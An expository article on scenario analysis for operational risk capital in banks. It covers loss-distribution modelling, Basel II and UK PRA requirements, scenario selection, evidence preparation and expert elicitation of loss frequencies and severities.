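# Scenario analysis for tail risks: workshop estimates, loss records and stress tests

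## What scenario analysis estimates, and why loss records are not enough

Scenario analysis is a method for estimating how often rare, very large losses will happen and how large they will be. It relies on the judgement of informed people about specific events that rarely appear in loss records. Each scenario describes the cause, course and cost of one such event, such as a flood that closes a data centre for a month or a court ruling that obliges a lender to repay ten years of fees. Banks have documented the method most fully. In the 2000s their regulators began to require capital against operational risk, which is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems or from external events, and accepted scenarios as part of the calculation.

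In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale discovered that one of its traders had bought EUR 49 billion of stock-index futures without authority and hidden them behind fictitious trades. The bank sold the futures within three days and lost EUR 6.4 billion. *Mission Green* (2008), the summary of the bank's internal inquiry, puts the net loss from the fraud at EUR 4.9 billion, because the trader had made a concealed profit of EUR 1.5 billion in 2007. What could the bank have said a year earlier about the chance of such a loss?

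According to Société Générale's *2008 Registration document* (2008), the bank had kept a database since 2003 of operational losses above EUR 10,000 (EUR 25,000 in its investment bank), and it monitored rogue trading as one of eight categories of operational risk. In 2007 the French Banking Commission reviewed the system and authorised the bank to use the Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA), the option in the international Basel II capital rules that let banks set operational risk capital with their own models. But the database held no loss close to the scale of the fraud. The bank put the overall cost of all its other operational losses at EUR 225 million "over the 2004-2007 period", which could mean a total or a yearly average. Even if it is a yearly average, the fraud cost more than five times as much as all the other operational losses in those four years combined.

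Five years without a disaster are weak evidence about how likely one is. Suppose a disastrous loss has the same chance $p$ of happening every year. The chance of seeing none in five years is then $(1-p)^5$, which is 99.5% if $p$ is 1 in 1,000, 95% if $p$ is 1 in 100, and still 59% if $p$ is 1 in 10. A clean record is consistent with all three. Five clean years would be surprising at the usual 5% level only if the annual chance were above about 45%. A clean record also gives no information about how large the loss would be if it happened.

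### Frequency, severity and the annual loss

A scenario estimate has two parts: frequency, the expected number of events per year, and severity, the size of the loss when an event happens. The Scenario-based AMA working group (2003), a group of banks that wanted to build capital models on scenarios, gave as examples a loss of EUR 10,000 three times a year and a loss of EUR 500,000 once in 100 years. On average, the first costs EUR 30,000 a year and the second EUR 5,000. A bank can budget for the first, but the second causes no loss in most years and a loss of EUR 500,000 when it happens.

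Capital has to cover the annual loss, the sum of all losses in one year. The standard model writes it as

$$Z = X_1 + X_2 + \dots + X_N$$

where $N$ is the number of events in the year and $X_1, X_2, \dots$ are their sizes. $N$ is itself random, so the sum has a different number of terms from year to year, and none at all in a year without events. Shevchenko (2009), in *Implementing Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk*, sets out the usual assumptions: the severities are independent draws from one distribution, and the number of events has no bearing on their size. For $N$ a common choice is the Poisson distribution, which fits events that occur independently of one another at a steady average rate. Practitioners call the whole construction the loss distribution approach.

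The distribution of $Z$ rarely has a simple formula, so a computer simulates it. The program draws the number of events, draws a severity for each, adds up the severities and stores the total, then repeats the process 100,000 times or more. The working group compared it to rolling dice, where a 3 on the frequency die means rolling the severity die three times and adding the results.

The stored totals give a quantile, the value that the annual loss stays below with a stated probability. Formally, the quantile at level $q$ is the smallest $z$ for which $\Pr[Z > z] \le 1-q$. Basel II set the standard at $q = 0.999$ for a one-year horizon, so the required capital is the annual loss that a bank would exceed in one year in 1,000, also called the 1-in-1,000-year loss. This describes the probability of a loss in the coming year, so it makes sense even for a bank that has existed for only twenty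 years. If a hundred banks each held exactly this much capital and their losses were unrelated, one of them would lose more than its capital about every ten years. The quantile does not measure how much more, a weakness that Embrechts, Furrer and Kaufmann point out in *Quantifying Regulatory Capital for Operational Risk*.

This quantile is hard to find because the severities of operational losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large values are common enough for a single loss to dominate the total. A popular model is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. If the logarithm has a mean of $\mu = 0$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma = 2$, half of all losses are smaller than 1 (in whatever unit), the average loss is 7.4, and one loss in 1,000 is larger than 483. The largest 1% of losses account for 37% of the expected cost.

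Real data can be more lopsided than that. *Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk Capital Modelling under Basel II* (Shevchenko and Peters, 2013) reproduces figures that US banks gave their supervisors in 2004, covering losses of USD 10,000 and more. Losses over clients, products and business practices that fell outside the eight standard business lines made up 0.4% of the events and 67% of the total amount lost. Shevchenko mentions an analysis of losses collected in 2002 in which the tails of some business lines were so heavy that the fitted distribution had no finite mean. For such a distribution, the average recorded loss never converges, however many losses are recorded.

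### How many losses a record would need

Suppose that a bank wants to read the 99.9% quantile straight from its records, without assuming any particular distribution. It sorts its $n$ losses by size and takes the one that 99.9% of the others lie below. Shevchenko and Peters calculated how far this estimate is likely to be from the truth. Its standard deviation is

$$\frac{\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}}{f(q_\alpha)\sqrt{n}}$$

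where $\alpha$ is the level (here 0.999), $q_\alpha$ the true quantile and $f(q_\alpha)$ the density of losses at that point, in other words how thickly losses of about that size are strewn. In the far tail the density is tiny. Neighbouring losses in the sorted list lie far apart, and the estimate jumps when one more loss comes in. If one defines the relative error $\varepsilon$ as two standard deviations divided by the quantile, and solves for $n$, the result is

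$$n = \frac{4\alpha(1-\alpha)}{\varepsilon^2\,\big(f(q_\alpha)\,q_\alpha\big)^2}$$

For the lognormal distribution with $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 2$, estimating the 99.9% quantile with an error of 10% requires 140,986 losses. With 1,000 losses, the error is nearly 1.2 times the quantile itself, because one expects only a single loss above the quantile and the estimate is the largest loss on record. Changing $\mu$ does not affect the number required, but reducing $\sigma$ to 1, which gives a much milder tail, lowers it to about 35,000.

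This is still the easier problem, because it concerns the size of one loss and the rule concerns the total for a year. With heavy tails the worst years are mostly years with one enormous loss, and so the quantile of the annual loss at level $q$ lies close to the quantile of a single loss at the higher level

$$p = 1 - \frac{1-q}{\mathrm{E}[N]}$$

where $\mathrm{E}[N]$ is the expected number of events per year. For a bank with ten losses a year, the 99.9% quantile of the annual loss corresponds to the 99.99% quantile of a single loss. Shevchenko and Peters find that 10% accuracy then takes about a million losses, or 100,000 years of records.

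Analysts usually estimate a quantile by fitting a distribution, which uses all the data instead of the few largest losses. If a bank knew that its losses were lognormal, the standard large-sample formulas imply that about 9,200 losses would pin down the 99.9% severity quantile to within 10%, and 1,000 losses would leave an error of about 30%. But the reduction in the data needed comes entirely from assuming the shape of the distribution. A thousand losses can show which curve fits the bulk of the data, but curves that agree there may differ enormously at the 99.9% quantile, which only about one loss in a thousand exceeds. Ames, Schuermann and Scott (2015), in *Bank Capital for Operational Risk*, attribute part of the instability of banks' capital figures to this extrapolation, since small changes in the data moved the results dramatically. (Two of the three worked for a consultancy, and the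 paper argues for looser rules, but the arithmetic above supports the same conclusion.) Cope, Mignola and colleagues, in *Challenges and pitfalls in measuring operational risk from loss data*, examined whether banks could meet the 99.9% standard with the internal and external data then available. They found many of the problems "insurmountable" and proposed changing the regulation.

### What the records leave out

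The calculation so far assumes that no losses are missing from the record, and that they are independent and all come from one unchanging distribution. Actual records fall well short of these assumptions.

Loss records are short. Most banks did not collect loss data until regulators asked for it. The Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches* (2019), the version of the rule text that applied from December 2019 to the end of 2022, required at least five years of internal loss data, or three for a bank new to the approach. Ames and colleagues remark that, for rare and severe kinds of loss, one cannot tell from such data whether a bank has been good or lucky.

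Pooling the records of many banks is of limited help. When Ames and colleagues wrote, the largest consortium, the Operational Riskdata eXchange, held about 350,000 losses from 65 firms. That is about a third of the million required by the calculation above, and the losses came from very different businesses. To protect its members, the consortium also removes the description of how each loss happened. A bank can see that another firm lost a large sum in trading, but not how, so it cannot judge whether the same thing might happen to it.

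Conditions also change. Embrechts and colleagues list business cycles, regulation and management interventions among the reasons why operational losses do not behave like repeated draws from one distribution, and they note that large losses may cluster. Penalties imposed by US regulators on financial firms, for example, reached USD 31.3 billion in 2012, 43.4 billion in 2013 and 61.7 billion in 2014, according to Ames and colleagues. A loss record that ended in 2007 would include none of these. Change can also make a record overstate risk. After a very large loss, banks across the industry usually fix the weakness that allowed it, but a model that includes the loss will still produce a higher capital figure.

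Loss records also suffer from survivorship bias. Shevchenko and Peters point out that external data typically lack the losses of companies that collapsed, including the losses a capital model is meant to anticipate. Suppose that any single loss larger than a firm's capital destroys both the firm and its loss records. The survivors' records then contain no losses much larger than their capital, whatever the true tail looks like beyond that point, and collecting more data from survivors would not fix this. Embrechts and colleagues describe a related effect inside banks, where older losses have dropped out of the databases, which therefore understate past losses. Databases built from newspaper reports have the opposite fault. They over-represent large losses because notorious losses are more likely to reach the press, and nobody knows exactly by how much.

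### What expert estimates add

Experts have not lived through a thousand years either, but people inside an organisation know things about a possible loss that no list of past amounts contains, such as how much money passes through a system, which controls depend on one person, and what went wrong at a competitor. A scenario breaks the loss into parts they know something about.

The loss from a hidden trading position depends on how large a position a trader could conceal and how far the market falls before the bank gets out. At Société Générale the position was EUR 49 billion and the fall was about 13%, which gives the loss of EUR 6.4 billion. Estimating either quantity does not require a record of earlier frauds. The frequency of such losses is harder to estimate this way, but people could look to other banks. Barings, for example, had gone bankrupt in 1995 because of one trader's derivatives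 losses.

A workshop in 2007 might still have got the answer wrong. The inspectors found that the trader's managers had regarded his product, a kind of warrant, as carrying the lowest operational risk. The limit on his desk's net position was EUR 125 million, and anyone who used that limit as the maximum in the scenario would have underestimated the position by a factor of almost 400. The bank was already analysing unfavourable scenarios as part of its AMA work, and it admitted in the registration document that its organisation for rare, high-loss risks was fairly recent and needed improvement. Scenario analysis lets colleagues challenge assumptions such as "the limits will hold", but it doesn't ensure that they will.

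The word "scenario" also has an older use in strategy. Scenario planning describes a few contrasting futures, such as one with cheap energy and open trade and another with neither, so that managers can check whether a plan would work in each. It doesn't assign probabilities to these futures, and doesn't need to for this purpose. Scenario analysis for tail risks has to produce numbers, because a disaster without an estimated frequency cannot be included in the sum $Z$.

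A forecast of a yes-or-no event gives a single probability, such as the chance that a certain bank will lose more than EUR 1 billion to unauthorised trading next year, and the outcome is known a year later. This probability can be calculated from a scenario estimate. If experts expect an unauthorised-trading event once in 20 years, and think that one such event in ten would cost more than EUR 1 billion, then losses above that size occur at a rate of $0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.005$ per year, and the chance of at least one next year is about 0.5%. The scenario estimate cannot be recovered from the probability, because a 0.5% chance of losing more than EUR 1 billion is compatible with a worst case of either EUR 1.1 billion or EUR 50 billion, and a bank needs to know which when it sets its capital.

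### The 2003 proposal and the Basel II rule

Banks proposed a full version of the method in May 2003, while the Basel Committee, the banking supervisors who write international capital standards, was still drafting Basel II. Dresdner Bank coordinated the Scenario-based AMA working group, whose ten named members included Barclays, Lloyds TSB, Credit Suisse First Boston and the settlement house Euroclear. The group argued that historical losses alone are a poor guide to an organisation whose systems, staff and products keep changing, and it wanted to put "what-if" questions at the centre of the capital model. The loss distribution approach, as the group described it, used scenarios only where data were sparse.

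The proposal has six steps. A bank first lists the resources it depends on, such as information technology, key staff and outside suppliers, and works out with each business unit how their failure would hurt that unit. Experts then estimate a typical value and an upper bound for the frequency and severity of each scenario, using loss data where good data exist. Next, auditors and the risk department challenge the estimates and compare them with actual losses. In the remaining steps, the bank turns the estimates into distribution parameters and runs a simulation to calculate how much capital it needs.

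The members had an interest in the outcome, since they were asking supervisors to recognise the approach as a basis for regulatory capital. They also said that contributing to the paper did not commit any of them to using the approach. The paper is evidence of what large banks thought workable in 2003, but it reports no trial of the method and so gives no evidence that the resulting figures were accurate.

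Basel II required AMA models to use scenario analysis along with internal losses, external losses, and factors describing the business environment and controls. The requirement appears in paragraph 675 of the 2006 text, which the handbook chapter *Scenario Analysis* quotes in full, and later in paragraph 30.17 of the Basel Committee's consolidated framework. A bank had to use expert opinion together with external data to evaluate its exposure to severe losses. It had to draw on experienced managers and risk specialists for "reasoned assessments of plausible severe losses", which could be expressed, for example, as parameters of a loss distribution. The bank also had to use scenarios to test its assumptions about correlation, in particular by estimating the total cost of several simultaneous operational losses. Over time, it had to compare the assessments with its actual losses and revise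 them.

The Committee gave general guidance on how much weight scenarios should carry, but no formula. It said that when losses are few and heavy-tailed, estimates of the 99.9% quantile from loss data may be unreliable and scenarios "may play a more dominant role", though loss data may dominate if they are good. It did not prescribe a distribution, and required only that a bank's method capture severe tail events and meet a standard comparable to the 99.9% quantile over one year. National authorities wrote the requirement into their own law, as South Africa did in its regulations under the *Banks Act, 1990*.

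The rule requires banks to check estimates of very rare losses against experience, but it gives scenarios the most weight where there is the least experience to check them against. The Committee has replaced the AMA with a *Standardised approach*, in force since 1 January 2023, which computes the requirement from a proxy in the bank's financial statements.

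## Choosing the scenarios and preparing the evidence

The United Kingdom is retiring the AMA as it adopts the latest Basel standards, but its bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), still expects firms to use scenarios when they work out how much capital they need. The current published standard is the PRA's *The Internal Capital Adequacy Assessment Process (ICAAP)* (2026), a supervisory statement of May 2026 that takes effect on 1 January 2027. In it, the PRA asks every bank, in proportion to its size, for an assessment comparable to the 99.9% standard over one year. It also lists good practices for the largest firms. If a large bank follows them, the PRA gives more weight to the bank's own capital assessment; otherwise, it relies more on the PRA's method.

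The fullest account of earlier practice is *Good practice guide to setting inputs for operational risk models*, by a working party of British actuaries (Kelliher, Acharyya and colleagues, 2016). The actuaries drew on regulation, published literature and professional experience, and the supervisor drew largely on the old AMA rules. Neither ran a trial comparing ways of choosing scenarios, so the reason behind each recommendation deserves as much attention as the recommendation.

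### From the risk register to a shortlist

Most large organisations keep a risk register, which lists the risks each unit has identified, with their ratings and controls. The Prudential Regulation Authority wants scenarios to draw on this register and represent its key risks. In the Basel Committee's *Basel Consolidated Guidelines* (2026), inherent risk is the risk before controls, and residual risk is what remains after them. If a bank ranks its register by residual risk, a danger with strong controls ends up near the bottom, and the workshop never discusses what would happen if those controls failed. Ranking by inherent risk as well brings such dangers back into consideration.

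The supervisor also expects firms to work both top-down, with senior managers asking what could cost the organisation a large part of its capital, and bottom-up, with business units describing where their own processes could break. For example, a bank's directors know about a plan to move ten million accounts to a new system, but they rarely know that one clerk reconciles a payments ledger in a spreadsheet. The clerk's unit knows about the spreadsheet but may not know that four other units rely on it.

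A list built in this way can still leave out relevant risks. The Basel rules sort operational losses into seven event types: fraud by insiders, fraud by outsiders, breaches of employment or workplace safety rules, misconduct towards clients or in the market, damage to physical assets, system failures and other disruptions, and errors in processing transactions. Under the UK standard, firms should cover all of them where relevant, so someone should check the shortlist against the seven types and ask why any are missing. An online bank that rents one small office may decide that damage to buildings cannot cost it much, but it should write down why.

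The list must also include past failings that have not yet come to light. Kelliher and colleagues warn that experts neglect these and concentrate on future control failures. British banks sold many of their unsuitable payment protection policies, a form of insurance on loans, before 2000. The regulator raised concerns in 2005, but the banks began to set aside large sums only in 2011. Lloyds Banking Group set aside GBP 3.2 billion early that year and about GBP 10 billion more by mid-2015. A workshop in 2004 that asked what the bank might do wrong the next year would have missed this loss. It would have had a better chance of finding it by asking whether a court might later condemn products the bank had already sold.

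A misconduct case that is already known may not need a scenario. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Pillar 2A review* (2026), the response to a consultation on the new standard, explains that the regulator's operational risk assessment of the largest firms focuses on misconduct that nobody yet knows about. The regulator generally covers the cost of known cases through a separate buffer based on stress tests. A bank that also wrote a scenario for a lawsuit already in court could hold capital twice for the same loss.

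How unlikely an event must be before it can be left out depends on the purpose of the analysis. Kelliher and colleagues imagine a London firm that chooses a fire or a bomb as its scenario for property damage and rejects a storm surge over the Thames Barrier as too remote. The barrier is meant to have a 1-in-1,000 chance of being breached in any year, but a 99.9% standard covers years of exactly that rarity, so "too remote" is a poor reason to reject the flood. Kelliher and colleagues advise asking separately which event would cause the largest possible loss in each category, whatever scenario the workshop has chosen.

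### Cutting risks into units

An entry such as "IT failure" is too broad to estimate because it covers both a payment file that arrives an hour late and the loss of a whole data centre, and nobody can give a single frequency and severity for both. In *Combining scenario analysis with loss data in operational risk quantification*, Cope uses a smaller unit, the loss-generating mechanism. Cope treats the losses in one category of a capital model as a combination of several streams, each with its own mechanism. The scenario analysis is done on these mechanisms, and a Bayesian method then combines the results with past losses.

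A little algebra shows why this helps. Suppose that the streams are independent, and that mechanism $i$ produces events as a Poisson process at a rate of $\lambda_i$ per year, with severity distribution $F_i$. The category as a whole then has

$$\lambda = \sum_i \lambda_i, \qquad F(x) = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda}\,F_i(x)$$

The severity distribution of the category is an average of the separate mechanisms' distributions, weighted by frequency, so frequent mechanisms dominate it. Suppose small software faults happen 50 times a year and cost EUR 20,000 on average, while the loss of a data centre happens once in 50 years and costs EUR 50 million on average. Each mechanism costs EUR 1 million in an average year, but only about one event in 2,500 is a data-centre loss. An expert describing the severity of "system failures" would have to think about the 99.96% quantile of a mixture before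 reaching the data-centre losses. If the mechanisms are separated, the expert only has to think about data-centre losses.

Basel II divides its seven event types into 20 subtypes, which another actuarial working party has split into some 350. According to Kelliher and colleagues, firms typically model at the level of the 20, because a scenario exercise for each of the 350 would be impractical. The Basel Committee's *Operational Risk* (2010), a draft of guidelines finalised in 2011, advises supervisors to be wary of banks with very few or very many categories. Very few categories force dissimilar events to share one distribution. With very many, each category contains too few losses to fit a distribution, and a bank that simply adds up the separate capital figures may get an unrealistically high total. A bank can keep some 20 categories in its model and still question experts about narrower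 mechanisms. A workable rule is that two events share a mechanism if the same controls would stop both and the same quantity, such as the number of customers affected, determines their cost.

Units can also overlap. Kelliher and colleagues give the example of theft by hackers, which fits both the Basel subtype for theft and fraud and the one for system security. If two workshops each estimate that the same attack happens once in 50 years, the model will count it twice, as if it happened once in 25. Or each group may assume that the other is covering the risk, and the model will leave it out. The remedy is to write down where each category ends and give every group the list of subtypes it has to cover.

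### One scenario written out

An invented bank has 4 million customers and two data centres. During a July heatwave the cooling fails at the main site, and the servers that run accounts and payments shut down. The second site should take over within two hours but cannot, because an upgrade nine days earlier stopped the copying of the payments database, and a technician had muted the alarm that would have revealed this. Branch staff turn to paper forms and can handle only about a tenth of the usual payments.

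In the moderate version engineers fill the gap from transaction logs, and the second site takes over after 12 hours. In the severe version their first attempt to restart the system corrupts the data at both sites. The bank has to rebuild its balances from payment records, customers go without reliable access for ten days, and a million payments go out twice. The costs might look like this, in millions of euros:

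| Cost item | Moderate: 12 hours | Severe: 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | 2.0 (40,000 customers at EUR 50) | 100 (1 million customers at EUR 100) |
| Duplicate payments never recovered | 0.2 (2% of EUR 10 million) | 10 (10% of EUR 100 million) |
| Contractors and hired equipment | 0.5 | 15 |
| Overtime, temporary staff, letters to customers | 0.3 | 16 |
| Repairs and replacement | 0.5 | 9 |
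| Investigation and legal fees | 0.5 | 10 |
| Regulatory fine | 0 | 40 |
| **Total** | **4.0** | **200** |

The items follow Kelliher and colleagues' list for recording losses. They exclude the ordinary salaries of staff who work on the problem, since the bank would pay these anyway, and the lost profit on potential customers who go elsewhere, since regulatory capital usually does not count future business. Insurance does not reduce the totals. The actuaries want insurance recoveries modelled separately so that the full exposure stays visible, and the UK supervisor gives no capital credit for operational risk insurance.

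The severe version costs 50 times as much as the moderate one. Half of each total is compensation, which rises by the same factor because 25 times as many customers receive twice as much each. The bank can use this breakdown to decide where to look for evidence. Raising the share of customers with a claim in the severe version from 25% to 35% would add EUR 40 million to the total, while doubling the repair bill would add only EUR 9 million. One of the good practices for large firms is to link the causes of a loss and the bank's exposure to the final figure in this way. Under the UK standard, every firm is expected to estimate, for each scenario, at least one loss in which safeguards and controls may fail.

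In its response to the consultation, the Prudential Regulation Authority allows firms to use the same underlying event, such as an outage, in both scenario analysis and resilience tests, which examine whether a bank can keep critical services going through a disruption. However, it does not accept one scenario to meet several sets of requirements. A bank that restores payments within its own time limit passes the resilience test but may still face large losses.

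### The evidence pack

The experts should receive the same evidence, in the same form, before they estimate anything. The Prudential Regulation Authority lists this among its good practices and adds that the process for selecting the data should be objective. *Calculated Risk*, an article for practitioners in The Actuary, describes a workshop in which the experts hear an explanation of the scenario and all the supporting data before they give their estimates.

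Internal losses come first in the evidence pack, although they provide little information about extreme cases. When the Basel Committee collected data in 2008 from 41 banks that used or planned to use the AMA, it found fewer than 40 losses above EUR 100 million, less than one per bank. Internal records can show how moderate events unfold and what they cost, but they have to group losses by cause to be useful for this. British banks faced millions of claims over payment protection insurance, and a database that lists each claim separately makes the affair look like a frequent, small loss.

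Near misses are failures that caused no loss, or even produced a gain. Kelliher and colleagues argue for recording them, because a record without them understates how often controls fail. In their derivatives example, a bank forgets to collect collateral from a trading partner. The bank normally loses nothing, since the collateral matters only if the partner defaults, but in a default the lapse makes the loss larger. The bank should decide whether to record a near miss by the loss it could have caused. In the data-centre scenario, a switchover test that failed on a quiet Sunday morning would have cost nothing, but it may be the best evidence the bank has. If a supplier runs the data centre, the contract should require the supplier to report such incidents.

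The state of the bank's controls shows whether past experience still applies. The pack draws on the bank's own control assessments, audit findings and indicators such as staff turnover and the number of IT outages or unfinished continuity plans. For the data centre, the experts would want to know when the bank last ran live payments from the second site and how long the switch took. Strategy papers belong in the pack too, because a planned system or product changes the exposure before it causes any losses.

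### Scaling other firms' losses

For evidence of severe losses, a bank has to look at other firms. The Operational Riskdata eXchange (ORX) has grown since Ames and colleagues described it, and its *operational risk loss data exchange* now holds more than EUR 500 billion of losses from over 100 firms. But it contains less independent evidence than its size suggests. Kelliher and colleagues observe that large operational losses often hit many firms at around the same time, as the fines for rigging the LIBOR interest rate did. They compare the problem to storm insurance, where pooling every insurer's claims since 2005 would still leave out the great storm that struck England in 1987.

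The bank first selects the relevant losses. A small building society can leave out the LIBOR fines because it had no part in setting the rate. The Basel Committee asks banks to apply their selection rules consistently, whatever the size of the loss. A bank that drops a loss because "nothing that big could happen here" has already assumed the answer the scenario should provide. Shevchenko and Peters point out that external data are sorted by Basel risk cell, whereas experts assess individual loss processes, so somebody has to work out which external losses came from the process under discussion. This may be impossible if the data are anonymous.

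The next step is to adjust the amounts to the bank's size. A common formula is

$$L_{\text{own}} = L_{\text{other}} \left(\frac{S_{\text{own}}}{S_{\text{other}}}\right)^{\beta}$$

where $L$ is the loss, $S$ a measure of size such as annual revenue, and $\beta$ a number estimated from data. Suppose that a bank with ten times the revenue lost EUR 100 million. If $\beta = 1$, losses grow in proportion to revenue and the equivalent loss is EUR 10 million. If $\beta = 0.25$ it is EUR 56 million, and if $\beta = 0$ size makes no difference and it stays at 100 million. The choice of exponent alone can change the answer by a factor of ten.

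Research has not settled how to scale external losses. Dahen and Dionne (2010), in *Scaling models for the severity and frequency of external operational loss data*, found that many variables help explain the size of a loss, and built a conversion formula from them. An earlier version of their model used location, business line and type of risk as well as firm size. Cope and Labbi, in *Operational loss scaling by exposure indicators*, examined the ORX data at different points of the loss distribution, because size might affect small and large losses differently. Reporting thresholds also complicate the comparison, since a database that omits losses below EUR 20,000 will show a higher average than one that starts at EUR 10,000. Torresetti and Le Pera, in *A comparison of alternative mixing models for external data in operational risk*, tested scaling by a size proxy on real losses and concluded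 that it did not seem a sensible way to bring external data into a loss distribution. Kelliher and colleagues found no generally accepted method.

In a scenario it is usually better to scale the quantity that causes the cost. Suppose a rival paid EUR 160 million in compensation to 2 million customers after an outage, or EUR 80 each. At that rate, the million claimants in the severe version above would receive EUR 80 million, which casts some doubt on the table's 100 million. For disputes with employees, the quantity to scale is headcount or payroll. Shared databases rarely give such details, so the evidence has to come from published accounts, court judgments and regulators' findings. A few well-documented cases are more useful to a workshop than a long list of scaled amounts.

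### Who does what

The facilitator, usually from the risk department, prepares the pack, runs the workshop and keeps the method consistent across groups. The UK good practices call for qualified facilitators and training for all participants.

A scenario usually needs subject experts from more than one department of the business. Kelliher and colleagues note that a scenario about processing errors needs the people who run payroll and deal in securities as well as those who serve customers. For the data centre, the engineers can judge how long an outage might last, but the complaints team knows more about compensation, which makes up half the cost. Under the Basel Committee's current guidelines, senior management and functions such as compliance and human resources also take part.

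An independent challenger then checks whether the list of scenarios is complete and the estimates are sound. The sources differ on who this should be. The Prudential Regulation Authority gives the task to the risk function, which is independent of the business units. But the risk function usually runs the workshops too, and Kelliher and colleagues suspect that this is why the Basel guidelines suggested internal audit or an outside reviewer. The actuaries would let the risk department do it if the reviewers are independent enough. In practice, the reviewers should at least not be the people who ran the workshops, because a facilitator who has spent a month on one scenario is unlikely to notice that another is missing. The challenger also needs to know the business well enough to see what the experts have left out.

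Finally, a committee approves the figures and, under the UK good practices, the selection of scenarios. Kelliher and colleagues suggest that the executive in charge of the relevant business area take responsibility for each result and present it to the board. They also want the file to contain the scenarios that the workshop rejected, and minutes showing who attended and what they disputed. The record of rejected scenarios lets a committee distinguish risks that the experts dismissed from risks that nobody mentioned.

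### Signs of a poor selection

The easiest fault to spot is a scenario list copied from last year with new dates. Some repetition is reasonable, since a bank's main dangers change slowly. But Kelliher and colleagues found that people who start from an old list tend to favour the scenarios already on it. A reviewer can compare the scenarios the bank has added and dropped with the changes in its products, systems and suppliers. If the bank has moved its accounts to an outside cloud provider and the list is the same, the bank has not reviewed the list properly.

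A second check is to compare the scenarios with the loss database. If the bank has already suffered every event on the list, the exercise repeats the record it was meant to extend. The same is true, to a slightly lesser degree, of a list made up of competitors' recent scandals.

It also helps to ask which control fails in each scenario. If none does, the estimate probably describes a bad day rather than a disaster. A trading-loss scenario that assumed Société Générale's position limits would hold would have had this fault. Some lists include control failures but leave out anything that insurance covers, a bias that Kelliher and colleagues also report. Such a list may omit a fire that destroys the head office, even though this could be the firm's largest loss before any insurance payment.

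## Asking experts how often and how much

After the experts have read the evidence, the facilitator asks them to estimate frequency and severity. ORX's *scenario quantification practices industry review* (2017) found "considerable diversity" in how banks do this. Canada's bank supervisor, OSFI, had already taken the problem to an industrial problem-solving workshop. OSFI's *Scenario quantification for operational risk modeling* (2014) says that a bank's scenario workshop usually produces a frequency, such as a 1-in-5-year event, and a range of costs, such as $100,000 to $500,000. A modeller cannot use that range until the experts also state how likely a loss is to fall outside it.

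### Five ways to word the question

Suppose that the invented bank with two data centres has three payment outages a year, most of them minor. One in ten costs more than EUR 2 million, and one in 50 more than EUR 10 million. If the costs follow a lognormal distribution, these figures determine it completely. An expert who believed in exactly this distribution would answer as follows:

| Form | Example question | Answer |
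|---|---|---|
| Frequency above an amount | How often does an outage cost us more than EUR 10 million? | Once every 17 years |
| Worst loss in a period | What is the worst loss from an outage in 5, 15 and 50 years? | EUR 3.2, 9.1 and 24 million |
| Frequency, then severity | How many outages do we have a year? Once one has happened, what cost does one in ten exceed, and one in 50? | 3 a year; EUR 2 and 10 million |
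| Counts in size bands | Of the next 100 outages, how many will cost under EUR 2 million, 2 to 10 million, and more? | 90, 8 and 2 |
| Distribution parameters | What are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of the cost in euros? | 11.8 and 2.08 |

The answers describe the same risk, but a payments manager would find some much easier to give than others. Shevchenko and Peters single out the question of how often losses exceed a stated amount. They found few published studies of how to question experts about operational risk, but those few suggest that practitioners understand this wording well. One of them, Alderweireld, Garcia and Léonard's *A practical operational risk scenario analysis quantification*, builds its method on simple questions to practitioners. The expert gives one number, in years, and does not have to separate the frequency of outages from their cost. The facilitator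 can choose amounts that mean something to the bank, such as a quarter's profit. But experts can understand the question and still answer it badly, and the stated amount may pull their estimate towards itself.

Asking for the worst loss in a given number of years avoids suggesting an amount. The Actuary gives periods of 5, 15 and 50 years as an example. Mentje and colleagues (2019), who consider this the most practical approach, mention a bank that chose 7, 20 and 100 years because it had seven years of loss data. Its experts could start from the largest loss in the data and raise or lower it depending on whether they expected the future to be worse or better. The 100-year question is more doubtful because few people have experience to draw on, although losses at similar banks can help.

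The question needs careful wording because "the worst loss in 50 years" has two reasonable meanings. It could be the loss that the bank exceeds once every 50 years on average, or the loss that the worst event of the next 50 years has an even chance of exceeding. If events follow a Poisson process, the bank exceeds the second loss only once every 72 years on average, because a rate of $\ln 2/50$ per year gives an even chance of no such event in 50 years. Mentje and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by asking for the loss level that the expert expects the bank to exceed once every $c$ years.

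Asking about frequency and severity separately matches the structure of the loss distribution approach. It also lets the engineers estimate how often an outage happens and the complaints team estimate how large the loss would be. The severity question is harder than it looks because the expert has to suppose that the outage has already happened and ignore how unlikely it was.

Counts of losses in size bands resemble a loss database, so experts can compare their answers directly with past years. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, describes a similar technique, the roulette method, in which each expert distributes counters over about ten bins. People find it simple, but they tend to spread the counters too evenly or arrange them into a pleasing shape. The method is also too coarse for rare losses, because an expert with 20 counters cannot express a probability between zero and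 5%.

Experts can also state the parameters of a distribution directly, as Basel II allowed. In the lognormal model of Lambrigger, Shevchenko and Wüthrich's *The Quantification of Operational Risk using Internal Data, Relevant External Data and Expert Opinions* (2009), each expert gives an opinion on the mean of the logarithm of the loss, and the model treats these opinions as normally distributed around the true value. This is mathematically convenient, but few managers think in logarithms. A facilitator can estimate the mean by asking for the cost that half of all outages exceed, here EUR 138,000, and taking its logarithm. The standard deviation has no everyday equivalent, and overstating it as 2.5 instead of 2.0 multiplies the 99.9% severity quantile by 4.7.

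In most workshops, it makes sense to ask experts how often losses exceed each of two or three amounts, and then to check their answers with a question in another form.

### The two formats in the PRA's reporting form

From January 2027 British banks will report scenarios to the PRA on form FSA075. According to the instructions, the PRA's *FSA075 Pillar 2 Operational risk scenario data* (2026), a firm should report at least thirteen scenarios: the ten with the highest impact that do not involve misconduct and the three worst that do. The firm ranks them by the capital each would require on its own at the 99.9% level.

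The firm must supply numbers for each scenario in at least one of two formats. It can give an annual frequency and at least two severities, with probabilities that apply once an event has happened. Or it can give at least two annual loss amounts, with probabilities that apply to any one year. In either case the amounts must belong to one coherent story, as the moderate and severe versions of the data-centre failure do. The amounts may differ because controls failed or because the economy was worse. A firm that has assessed more than two amounts must report them all.

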